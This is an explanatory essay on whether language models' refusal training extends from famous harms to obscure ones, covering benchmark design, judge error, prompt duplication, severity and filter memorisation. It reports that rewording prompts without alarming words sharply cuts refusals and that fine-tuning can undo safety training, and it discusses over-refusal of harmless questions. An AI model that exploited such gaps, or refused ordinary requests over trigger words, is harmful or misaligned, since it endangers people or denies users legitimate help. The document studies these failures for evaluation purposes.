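# Do Refusals Learned on Famous Harms Extend to Obscure Ones?

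## What refusal training teaches and what makes a harm famous

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents (pretraining), then train it to answer users' requests. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or limit its help with them. In a refusal, the model declines to do what the user asked.

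Developers cannot list every harmful request in advance, so they train a model on a sample and rely on its refusals extending to the rest. Many of the examples are blunt requests involving harms that most people could name, such as bombs or stolen passwords. A model that refuses all of these may still comply with an equally dangerous request involving a harm few people have heard of, depending on what it learned from the examples.

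### How a model learns to refuse

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to write a sick note and sign it with a parent's name, and the developer wants the chatbot to decline.

For supervised examples, a person or another model writes the response the developer wants, perhaps a short apology and an offer to help with an honest message to the school. Training then makes that response more likely after that request. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, 89,642 of the smaller reasoning model's about 2.27 million supervised prompts came from safety datasets, or roughly 4%.

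Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, such as a refusal to forge a note and a forged note, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the model answers each harmful prompt several times, and a prompt yields a pair when the model has produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer. Other developers pay people to rank responses, and the rankings reflect those people's habits. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators at OpenAI favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

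Training on written rules replaces some of that human ranking. The developer describes a good response (for the sick note, one that declines without lecturing the pupil), a second model grades each response against the rules, and training rewards high grades. Mu and colleagues used rules that distinguish three kinds of response: compliance, a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement of inability, and a soft refusal, which responds to the user's situation.

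The training stages do not contribute equally to safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised training cut the rate to 3.0% in the chat version. The preference stage raised the rate again, and the final model's was 3.9%. One possible reason is that many of Olmo 3's preference pairs set a strong model's response against a weak model's, a difference in general quality that has little to do with refusing.

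Examples and pairs show a model which requests to refuse but not why, and several findings suggest that it can fit them without learning much about harm. *How I Aligned Your Model* adds short harmless requests to its training data because the safety data would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals, and the model could learn to treat brevity as a cue to refuse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares three training targets: a stock refusal, a stock sentence about something unrelated, and safety responses written for each prompt. Learning the stock refusal looked like learning to produce one fixed output whatever the input. This result is more about the wording of refusals than about when to refuse, but it does mean that training on a stock refusal does little to make the model connect its response to the particular harm.

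Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) make a related complaint in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They describe refusal training as a yes-or-no decision about a request, based on the intent its wording implies. When they asked the company's o3 model for the same technical information in two ways, it fully answered the neutral request and refused the one that sounded more malicious.

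### How evaluators score refusals

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests, most or all of them harmful, with a rule for scoring the responses. Benchmarks usually sort the requests into harm categories such as fraud, malware or self-harm. An evaluator sends each request to the model being tested, and a judge, usually another model but sometimes a person, labels each response.

The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. If J is 1 when the judge finds that a response fulfils the request and 0 otherwise, then over n requests

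attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

The word "attack" covers a plain request as well as a disguised one.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. If a model refuses 150 of 200 harmful requests, fulfils 30 and answers 20 with rambling or irrelevant text, its refusal rate is 75% and its attack success rate is 15%. *Olmo 3* reports "refusal accuracy" as one minus the attack success rate, which here would be 85% because the 20 rambling or irrelevant answers would count as refusals.

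This matters a good deal for obscure harms, because a model that does not understand a request may ramble. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of country-specific harms, tested models built for a single country's language. Of the seven with attack success rates below 35%, four gave irrelevant or incoherent responses more often than proper refusals. Latif and colleagues guard against the related problem of missing answers by reporting how often the model gave an answer at all. A response can also open with a refusal and then supply useful material, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, treats refusal as an intermediate signal and scores the harm in the response separately.

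The judge is another source of error. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to the same responses. For one model, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The effect also varied by category, reaching 39.6 percentage points for copyright and zero for harassment.

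Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on which requests the evaluator samples, what counts as success, and whether the model gets one try or many. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and the judge measures them well. In a comparison of famous with obscure harms, the requests differ on purpose, so everything else has to match, including the judge's competence on both kinds, which is hard to arrange. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge, simply asked how usable a hazardous scientific answer was, reached an agreement score of 0.548 with experts, where 1 is perfect. A checklist backed by retrieved evidence raised the score to 0.764. A judge that misses specialist hazards will pass dangerous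 answers as harmless, making the model look safer on obscure harms than it is.

### Salience and severity

Salience is how prominent a harm is in public culture and in the data developers use to train and test models. Severity is how much damage would result if the model complied with the request and somebody acted on the answer. A harm's prominence can differ greatly from the damage it does, as news coverage shows. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States with their coverage in three large news outlets. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths.

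The obvious way to measure salience is to count how often a term and its common aliases appear in text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Olmo 3's training text. The counts had a correlation of about 0.76 with Wikipedia page views overall, but only about 0.10 among the rarest names. The overall figure is probably inflated, because the sample included only the rarest and most common names of each type. Page views can therefore be used to separate famous hazards from obscure ones, but they are close to useless for ranking the obscure ones. That ranking requires the training corpus, which most developers do not publish.

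How often a harm appears in safety datasets needs to be counted separately from how often it appears in other text. A substance may appear constantly in chemistry textbooks and never in a refusal example, and the refusal examples are the closer measure of what a model learned to refuse. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counts words and phrases in safety datasets and finds an unusual excess of openly negative ones such as "steal", so the datasets may make certain words famous as much as certain harms.

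Experts in the field should judge severity without relying on the hazard's reputation. The harm category can't replace that judgement. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that a privacy harm can be a draft that someone can still delete or a disclosure that nobody can take back. Li and colleagues rate their 2,400 hazardous questions on five levels, based on the scale and irreversibility of the possible harm and the hazard's place on official control lists. Three language models did most of the rating by majority vote, and human experts settled the ties and refusals. This requires less expert work, but the raters are the same kind of system as the models being tested. Mozafari and colleagues found that a model's judgements of popularity track the frequencies in its training data, and its judgements of danger might do the same.

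Experts also have trouble rating harm consistently. Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates rate responses to 173 high-risk queries, which took about an hour and a half per item. Their agreement on a single overall harm score was only moderate, at 0.568 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed much more on whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.811) and on how much the response added to what is publicly available (0.768). These ratings were of responses, but it seems sensible to rate requests the same way, by scoring the parts of severity separately and then combining them.

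A harm's fame also varies from place to place. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes IndoSafety, a benchmark that includes risks missing from translated English prompts, such as regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology. A harm familiar to Indonesian newspaper readers can be obscure to a model whose safety examples are mostly English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation across languages, also distinguishes harms that societies share from harms specific to one place.

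The language of a request matters separately from how local the harm is. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, within a language, models' internal representations of literally translated and locally adapted harmful prompts closely resembled each other, but both were only weakly connected to the models' representation of harm in English. This evidence is correlational. Still, an evaluator who changes the language and the harm together won't know which one changed the refusal rate.

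### Three ways for a request to be less salient

"Obscure" can mean several things, and they call for different tests.

- The topic is rare. Few documents mention it, though anyone who had it explained would see the danger. A fraud that exists only within one small trade would qualify.
- The topic is familiar but the words are plain. A request about theft may contain no word that people associate with crime.
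- Only a specialist recognises the hazard. *PASTABench* (2026), which tests whether models foresee accidents, includes an autoclave (a pressurised steriliser) running above its temperature limit, in a description with no word for danger.

Real test sets differ in more than how famous their harms are. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of hazards that take scientific knowledge to understand, reports that GPT-4.1 can score as low as zero violations on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, while frontier models do far worse on SoSBench. GPT-5 models did worst in pharmacology, with a violation rate of 0.418. SoSBench's topics are rarer than AdvBench's and its hazards are more technical, and the wording may differ too, so the gap alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

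### Four things a model may have learned

The most hopeful possibility is that the model learns a general concept of harm, something like "this would help to hurt someone", and applies it to any request.

Another possibility is that refusal training teaches a list of topics. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examines Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data are public, so the topics it learned to refuse are known. An automated search of the model's behaviour recovered 83% of these topics, and asking the model for its forbidden topics recovered 77%. This hypothesis predicts that such a list can be recovered, but a model with a general concept of harm would refuse those topics too.

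A cruder possibility is lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to refuse particular words instead of the harm they usually accompany. A trigger word is one that makes refusal more likely whatever the request means. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) names two prevalent shortcuts in safety training, lexical triggers and accidents of formatting. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests for trigger words directly by training five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful queries. In each version's training data, only the responses to queries with one chosen word, such as "steal", contain a refusal statement, while the rest give reasons alone. The test then measures compliance with harmless queries that contain each word. If refusals rise mainly for the chosen word, that word has become a trigger.

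The last possibility is that the model has a sound concept of harm but cannot apply it because it does not recognise the hazard. This is plausible in technical fields. In *LabSafety Bench* (2024), none of the 19 models tested exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying laboratory hazards. A model can also fail to recognise a hazard it knows about. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) put language models in control of robots. In 174 runs where a model went along with a dangerous task at a burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cite those hazards when asked in text. The study distinguishes these cases from "alignment failure", in which the model identifies the object and understands the action but does not judge it wrong.

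The hypotheses predict different behaviour:

| What the model learned | Famous harm, blunt words | Obscure harm: rare topic | Obscure harm: familiar topic, plain words | Obscure harm: specialist hazard | Harmless request that sounds dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concept of harm | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| List of topics | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers, unless the topic is listed | Refuses if the topic is listed |
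| List of words | Refuses | Refuses only if a listed word occurs | Answers | Answers, unless a listed word occurs | Refuses if a listed word occurs |
| Concept without recognition | Refuses | Refuses if the danger is plain to a layperson | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

All four predict refusal of famous harms, so a perfect score on a benchmark of famous harms is not evidence for one over another. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is more informative, because a model with a word list may refuse it, while a model with a general concept of harm should answer. Phrasing a request about a famous harm in plain words distinguishes a word list from a topic list. A topic list and a concept without recognition are the hardest to distinguish, since both lead the model to answer a specialist's hazardous request. One way to distinguish them is to state the danger in the prompt, because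 a model that lacked only recognition should then refuse, while a model with a topic list should still answer.

A real model may well have learned some of each, so the predictions would concern refusal rates and not single responses. Obscurity can also increase refusals. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the preference data behind reward models lean heavily towards common topics, and that models extend safety refusals to obscure but harmless questions. A model might therefore refuse an obscure harmful request only because the topic is unfamiliar, and testing this requires asking it harmless questions that are just as obscure.

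## Checking which harms a safety benchmark covers

A model's refusal rate on a benchmark is an average over the requests the benchmark's makers wrote. If most of those requests involve a few famous harms, a model can score well while being tested on very few obscure ones. An evaluator can check for this before testing any model, because the check requires only the prompts.

The evaluator first assigns each prompt a harm category, then converts the prompts into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) so that a program can compare them. Next, the evaluator merges near-duplicates, or prompts that test the same intent in almost the same words. The evaluator then counts the remaining distinct intents and compares the counts with an expert list of harms organized by severity. Each step involves a choice that can change the result, sometimes by a lot.

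### How two early benchmarks came to contain what they do

AdvBench dates from 2023 and contains 520 harmful instructions. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used it to measure refusals and found it highly repetitive. They describe the 24 instructions that mention a bomb as slight variations on a single question. Another 19 contain the phrase "insider trading" and 17 contain "government database", so three topics may take up more than a tenth of the set. AdvBench also omits many large-scale risks, such as biological weapons. Lermen and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, in which only 7 of 783 questions mention a bomb. But they had GPT-4 write ten prompts from each seed prompt, so the questions come from only about 80 seeds, and an audit might well find near-duplicates there too.

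Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) aimed for more breadth in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. It has 200 standard requests modelled on older sets such as AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a background passage, and 110 that come with an image. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote the behaviours by hand with the summary as a guide. The seven categories, which include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons, roughly reflect the areas of most concern. Mazeika and colleagues cite recent regulatory discussion and high-profile lawsuits as evidence of that concern, which comes close to choosing harms by salience.

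They also removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. This is sensible in a test of refusal, since a model should not refuse a student's ordinary question. But specialist hazards often have legitimate uses, so the filter probably excluded obscure technical hazards more often than famous crimes.

In a small check by Mazeika and colleagues, one of them tried to fulfil 20 random requests from each of several sets with ten minutes of Google searching. This worked for half of the AdvBench sample and none of the sampled HarmBench requests with background passages. With only 20 requests, the true figure for AdvBench could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, but the result suggests that many of its requests are less dangerous than they sound, because a model that complies adds little to what a search engine already offers.

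### Sorting prompts into categories

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) carried out the labelling step on ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They pooled the datasets' own category lists, split up vague entries such as "illegal activities", and had GPT-4 assign each prompt to a category. Four of them then read the prompts that GPT-4 had put under "Others" and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes. The final list had 44 categories.

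The ten datasets leaned heavily towards system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. They had only about a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud, and few on violations of personal privacy or crimes involving animals.

This only partly matches the idea that benchmarks concentrate on culturally famous harms. Hacking and fraud are famous, but the promotion of stereotypes has long worried people who study language models, which is different from being famous with the public. Self-harm, which nearly everyone has heard of, was among the scarce categories. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter severely criticise AdvBench and HarmBench on other grounds, but they consider topic diversity generally adequate in safety datasets and leave it out of their analysis.

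Category counts are weak evidence of whether tests cover obscure harms. A category such as fraud includes both schemes that everybody knows and schemes that exist only within one small trade. Fifty prompts about well-known schemes can make the whole category look well covered. To see the difference, an evaluator has to label each prompt by how well known the harm is, as well as by category. Wikipedia page views are a good enough measure for this.

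The choice of taxonomy also affects how much each harm counts. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten per category, so crimes involving animals count as much as self-harm. Splitting self-harm into three categories would have given it three times as many requests. A longer list of categories doesn't guarantee more testing. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines 13 hazard categories but has tests for only seven. Its 43,090 test prompts cover less than their number suggests, because they were made by inserting sentence fragments into a set of templates.

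The language model that labels the prompts can also introduce errors, because it can put a request in the wrong category when it does not recognise an obscure hazard. A human check of the prompts labelled "Others", as in SORRY-Bench, misses those that the model wrongly put in a specific category. An evaluator who cares about obscure harms should also have specialists read a random sample of the prompts in the specific categories.

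### Embedding the prompts and merging near-duplicates

An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The evaluator picks a threshold and treats any pair above it as near-duplicates.

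Golchin and Wetter compared every pair of prompts within AdvBench, and every pair within HarmBench's 200 standard requests, using similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. They called a prompt unique if no other prompt's similarity to it exceeded the threshold, and duplicated otherwise. For comparison, they used random samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems whose makers had no particular reason to avoid repetition.

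At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to at least one other, and over 11% were still duplicated at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench had far less duplication, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems.

Comparing AdvBench with maths problems may be unfair because the prompts differ in form. Maths problems describe different characters and objects, while AdvBench's prompts are short commands (Xie and colleagues note that all of them are in the imperative), and shared openings raise similarity even when the intents differ. Golchin and Wetter chose a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, partly to limit this effect. HarmBench is a fairer comparison because its standard requests are also brief, self-contained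 and modelled on AdvBench. At the same threshold, 16% of them are duplicated, compared with about 89% of AdvBench's, and the form of the prompts can't explain most of that difference.

In a later step, Golchin and Wetter merged AdvBench's duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 and kept one prompt from each group. That left 207 of the 520 prompts, or an average of two and a half prompts per intent. This is a better measure of how many intents AdvBench tests than the 11% figure, which would imply only about 57. The 11% excludes every prompt that has a near-copy, so a group of ten near-copies adds nothing to it, even though the group contains one intent. Golchin and Wetter kept all 200 HarmBench requests, which is odd because their own analysis found only 85% uniqueness in HarmBench at 0.9, so some requests should have been merged.

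There is no generally accepted similarity threshold for counting prompts as duplicates, but the choice has a large effect. In AdvBench, the share of duplicated prompts falls from about 89% at a threshold of 0.85 to somewhat over 45% at 0.95. A practical way to choose is to have two people read a few dozen pairs on either side of a candidate threshold and decide separately whether each pair tests the same intent. The evaluator should then report the number of intents at several thresholds, not just the chosen one. A program that merges all linked prompts can also group prompts that have little in common. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, it will put A and C together, and in a large set such chains can combine a whole topic into one group.

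The embedding model can place requests too close together or too far apart. A request to forge a sick note and a request to spot a forged one share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors may be very close although only one is harmful. Two requests about the same specialist hazard may be far apart if one uses a trade's jargon and the other uses lay terms. General embedding models are also trained on little text about rare subjects, and may place rare terms close together just because they are all rare. An audit would then merge distinct obscure hazards and undercount the prompts that matter most here.

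Using two embedding models guards against some of this. *Video-Index* (2026), a study of overlap among video-understanding benchmarks, counted two questions as near-duplicates only if their similarity reached 0.9 under one model and a second model confirmed the match. The shares of near-duplicates found by the two models had a correlation of 0.90, so the overall pattern of overlap did not depend much on the model, though whether a particular pair counted as a near-duplicate still might.

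A cruder alternative is to compare the characters in the prompts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, splits each prompt into overlapping eight-character strings, then divides the number of strings two prompts share by the number that appear in either. At a threshold of 0.80, this method found 38 redundant queries among 200, all from a single source of questions about laboratory protocols. It requires no judgement about meaning, but it misses paraphrases, so it gives only a lower limit on duplication.

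Researchers can also use vectors to group prompts by meaning, without ready-made categories. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reduced the vectors for prompts from five newer benchmarks to two dimensions, then had a program group them. They settled on six clusters. The benchmarks had different emphases. GretelAI concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix on self-harm, which the ten older datasets had neglected. Which harms count as over-represented therefore depends on which benchmarks are compared.

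Bennion and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how distinct the clusters were. For each prompt, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means clean separation and 0 means overlap. Their average was 0.470, so the clusters are real but partly overlap. Some of the separation may come from format, since the typical prompt was over 700 characters long in two of the benchmarks and between 55 and 136 in the other three. One method of choosing the number of clusters gave five, and another gave six. GPT-4 named the clusters from four prompts each and never chose the available label "Other".

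A more basic drawback is that the method assigns every prompt to one of six groups, so a lone prompt about a rare hazard is counted as part of the nearest large group. Clustering helps show which harms a benchmark mostly covers, but it is nearly useless for checking whether the benchmark includes a particular rare one.

Duplication across benchmarks also matters, because evaluators tend to treat agreement between benchmarks as confirmation. When benchmarks share prompts, good results on four of them are weaker evidence than good results on four independent tests. Golchin and Wetter found 25 AdvBench prompts among the 313 in StrongREJECT, another popular set, and removed them before testing. They counted over 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

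### What duplicates do to a score

Consider a benchmark of 100 prompts. Sixty are near-copies of five famous intents, twelve copies of each, and the model refuses them all. The remaining 40 each test a different obscure intent, and the model refuses half. Counting by prompt,

(60 + 20) / 100 = 80%.

Counting by intent, there are 5 famous and 40 obscure ones, and the model refuses all of the first and 20 of the second:

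(5 + 20) / 45 ≈ 56%.

The two averages describe the same model and differ only in the unit being averaged. Neither shows the gap between 100% on famous intents and 50% on obscure ones, so an evaluator should report those two figures as well.

*FUSE* is less critical of duplication, claiming that it does not shift an average in expectation. This is true if the model is as likely to refuse duplicated prompts as unique ones. But it is false when benchmark writers keep returning to the harms that models refuse most reliably, as in the example. A writer who produces two dozen versions of one bomb question seems to be doing this.

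Everyone agrees that copies make a score look more certain than it is. Suppose a model always treats all the copies of an intent alike. If the groups of copies have sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, with single prompts counting as groups of one, the average over all the prompts is about as reliable as an average over

(m₁ + m₂ + …)² / (m₁² + m₂² + …)

independent prompts. In the example, that is 100² / (5 × 12² + 40), or about 13. The evaluator ran 100 prompts and has the statistical precision of 13, because the outcome for each famous intent counts twelve times.

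*FUSE* estimates that its 200 queries amount to 162 distinct ones, which would make the usual error bars too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. This weights the 162 equally, although one group has twelve copies and another nine. If copies always get the same result, applying the formula above to the published group sizes gives about 82 independent queries and a factor of 1.56. The true factor could be anywhere between 1 and 1.56, depending on how often copies get the same result.

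### Comparing the counts with a list of severe harms

In the last step, specialists list, without looking at the benchmark, the kinds of request that would do the most damage if a model fulfilled them. The evaluator then counts how many distinct intents the benchmark includes for each kind. If the count is zero, even a high score on the benchmark gives no direct information about that harm.

Most benchmarks provide little information for this check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of those, 14 justify the levels by reference to earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. The review also found that 170 of the 210 (81%) test only risks that their makers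 had defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts. This figure does not establish a bias towards famous harms, because makers can define a risk in advance that almost no one else knows about.

The severity list can bring back the bias it is meant to expose. Company usage policies respond to public worries, as HarmBench's construction shows, and an official control list covers what regulators have already noticed. It seems wise to ask specialists from several fields to write their lists separately before comparing them. Even then, the list will leave out hazards none of them thought of.

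Publishing a benchmark also pushes it towards famous harms. Vidgen and colleagues wanted to release their prompts openly, so they left out niche terms specific to particular hazards, which they acknowledge made the tests less effective. Their caution is reasonable, since a public list of obscure and severe hazards would help people who want to cause harm. But it means that a responsible public benchmark will tend to be weakest on harms that are both obscure and severe, and that evaluators have to test those harms with private prompts.

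Yu and colleagues propose a different correction, which is to weight results by how often people actually make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, a small difference. In a collection of real conversations with chatbots, self-harm requests made up 5 of every 10,000 queries, and hateful or toxic ones made up 14. Multiplying each prevalence by the share of requests the model did not refuse gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries and about 69 unrefused hateful or toxic ones.

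This weighting can hide a model's failure to refuse requests about an obscure hazard. Hardly anyone asks about the hazard, so the weighted result is close to zero whether the model always refuses or never does. Yu and colleagues do say that risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, so a rare harm can still be a large risk if it is catastrophic. An evaluator who weights by prevalence alone will conclude that obscure harms don't matter, which may be right for a minor fraud but is badly wrong for a weapon.

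### How many prompts an obscure harm needs

Once the audit has found a gap, somebody has to write prompts to fill it, and a handful is not enough. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all the requests of some kind. The chance that it gets through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

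p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 10, p is about 0.26, so a model that refuses all ten prompts in one of SORRY-Bench's categories could still fail to refuse about a quarter of requests in that category.

| Prompts, all refused | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that failed on 10% of requests in each of 44 categories would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of a perfect score on any ten prompts. With ten prompts per category, about 15 categories would therefore show no failures. Someone reading the results by category would mistake those 15 for strengths, although the model would be equally weak in all 44.

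The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which near-duplicates are not. If the ten prompts are rewordings of just two requests, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, n is effectively 2, and a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of 78%.

These numbers are hard to reach for obscure harms. A narrow hazard may not have 59 different intents, and specialists who could write them are expensive. The evaluator can instead pool related hazards, such as all the obscure ones within a field, and report a single failure rate for the pool. That rate is meaningful, but it doesn't show how often the model fails on each hazard.

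### Private tests and fresh prompts

Developers also test their models on prompts that they don't publish. Golchin and Wetter argue that these private tests probably share the flaws of the public ones. They studied only public datasets, but when they reworded prompts to remove openly negative language, refusals fell sharply in models from every developer they tried. Those models had appeared reasonably safe in both the public tests and the developers' internal ones. These matching results aren't direct evidence of what the private tests contain, because very different sets of prompts can produce the same result.

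There are good reasons to keep a benchmark's prompts secret. Vidgen and colleagues point out that published prompts can end up in the web text used to train models, and that a developer can also deliberately tune a model to a known test. They cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, which keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But an audit does not require publishing the prompts. The benchmark's developer could release the number of prompts per category, the number of distinct intents at a stated threshold, and the share that specialists consider obscure, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

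If models learn the published tests, they should do worse on new prompts. Some of the evidence comes from filters, separate programs that screen messages for harmful content. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts for the nine filters with a published comparison.

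The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts. The fresh set is nearly all harmful (135 of 145), while the public set contains about 500 harmless prompts, mostly ordinary conversations. A filter that lets everything through would score well on those 500 and badly on the fresh set, without having memorised anything. The last two columns below roughly correct for this by leaving out the harmless prompts. They are calculated from Young's published totals, and they give ranges because those totals don't separate out the results for the ten harmless fresh prompts.

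| Filter | Public, all | Fresh, all | Public, harmful only | Fresh, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point drop nearly disappears. It misses most harmful prompts, both old and new. The two strongest filters still show a drop of 40 points or more, which harmless conversations cannot explain.

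Memorisation is only one possible explanation for the remaining gap. The fresh prompts are phrased quite differently from the public ones, and Young wrote them with particular weaknesses in mind, so the filters may have done worse because of the phrasing rather than the novelty. Young concedes that the gap doesn't prove the filters were trained on the public prompts. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Finally, a filter does a different job from a model that decides whether to refuse, so the drop may not be the same size in such a model.

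*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap. An existing detector with 184 million parameters got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but zero on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that were new to it. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so a zero means the detector caught none. Such an extreme result suggests a mismatch between the detector and the prompts at least as much as it suggests memorisation. JailbreakBench is also public, so the prompts were new only to this detector.

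A cleaner comparison needs public and private prompts that differ only in exposure. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that allows one. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it, commissioned new prompts from three suppliers and randomly drew two sets of 12,000 from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public, while the other stays confidential and determines the grade. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting. Because the split was random, a model that does clearly better on the practice set has probably learned that set.

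A thousand prompts per category is large by the field's standards, but not quite enough to confirm the benchmark's top grade, which allows at most 0.1% unsafe responses. A model with no unsafe responses in a category could still have a true rate of 0.3%. Both sets are drawn at random from one pool, so an obscure hazard that the suppliers never thought of is missing from both, and a model can do equally well on the two sets without being tested on that hazard.

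## Testing whether refusals follow words or harm

Most prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are harmful and sound harmful. A model that refuses them may be reacting to the danger, to words such as "steal", or to both, and its refusal rate doesn't show which. To find out, an evaluator has to change the wording while the request stays equally harmful, or change the harm while the wording stays equally alarming.

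Researchers have tried three designs. They add a loaded word that plays no part in the request, or they replace a loaded word with a milder one that means the same. In the third design they sort requests into four groups, one for each combination of harmful or harmless content and alarming or plain wording. If R is the refusal rate in a group, the four groups give

word effect among harmful requests = R(harmful, alarming) − R(harmful, plain)

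harm effect among alarming requests = R(harmful, alarming) − R(harmless, alarming),

and the same two differences for harmless requests and for plain ones. A model that has learned only a list of words would show no harm effect once the wording matches. A model with a general concept of harm, which also recognises the hazards, would show no word effect.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

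The term "lexical overfitting" comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to measure part of this. The researchers wrote 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others put a violent word in a safe context, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft, or ask for a definition or a historical fact. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to produce 200 clearly harmful questions, so that "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) became "kill a person".

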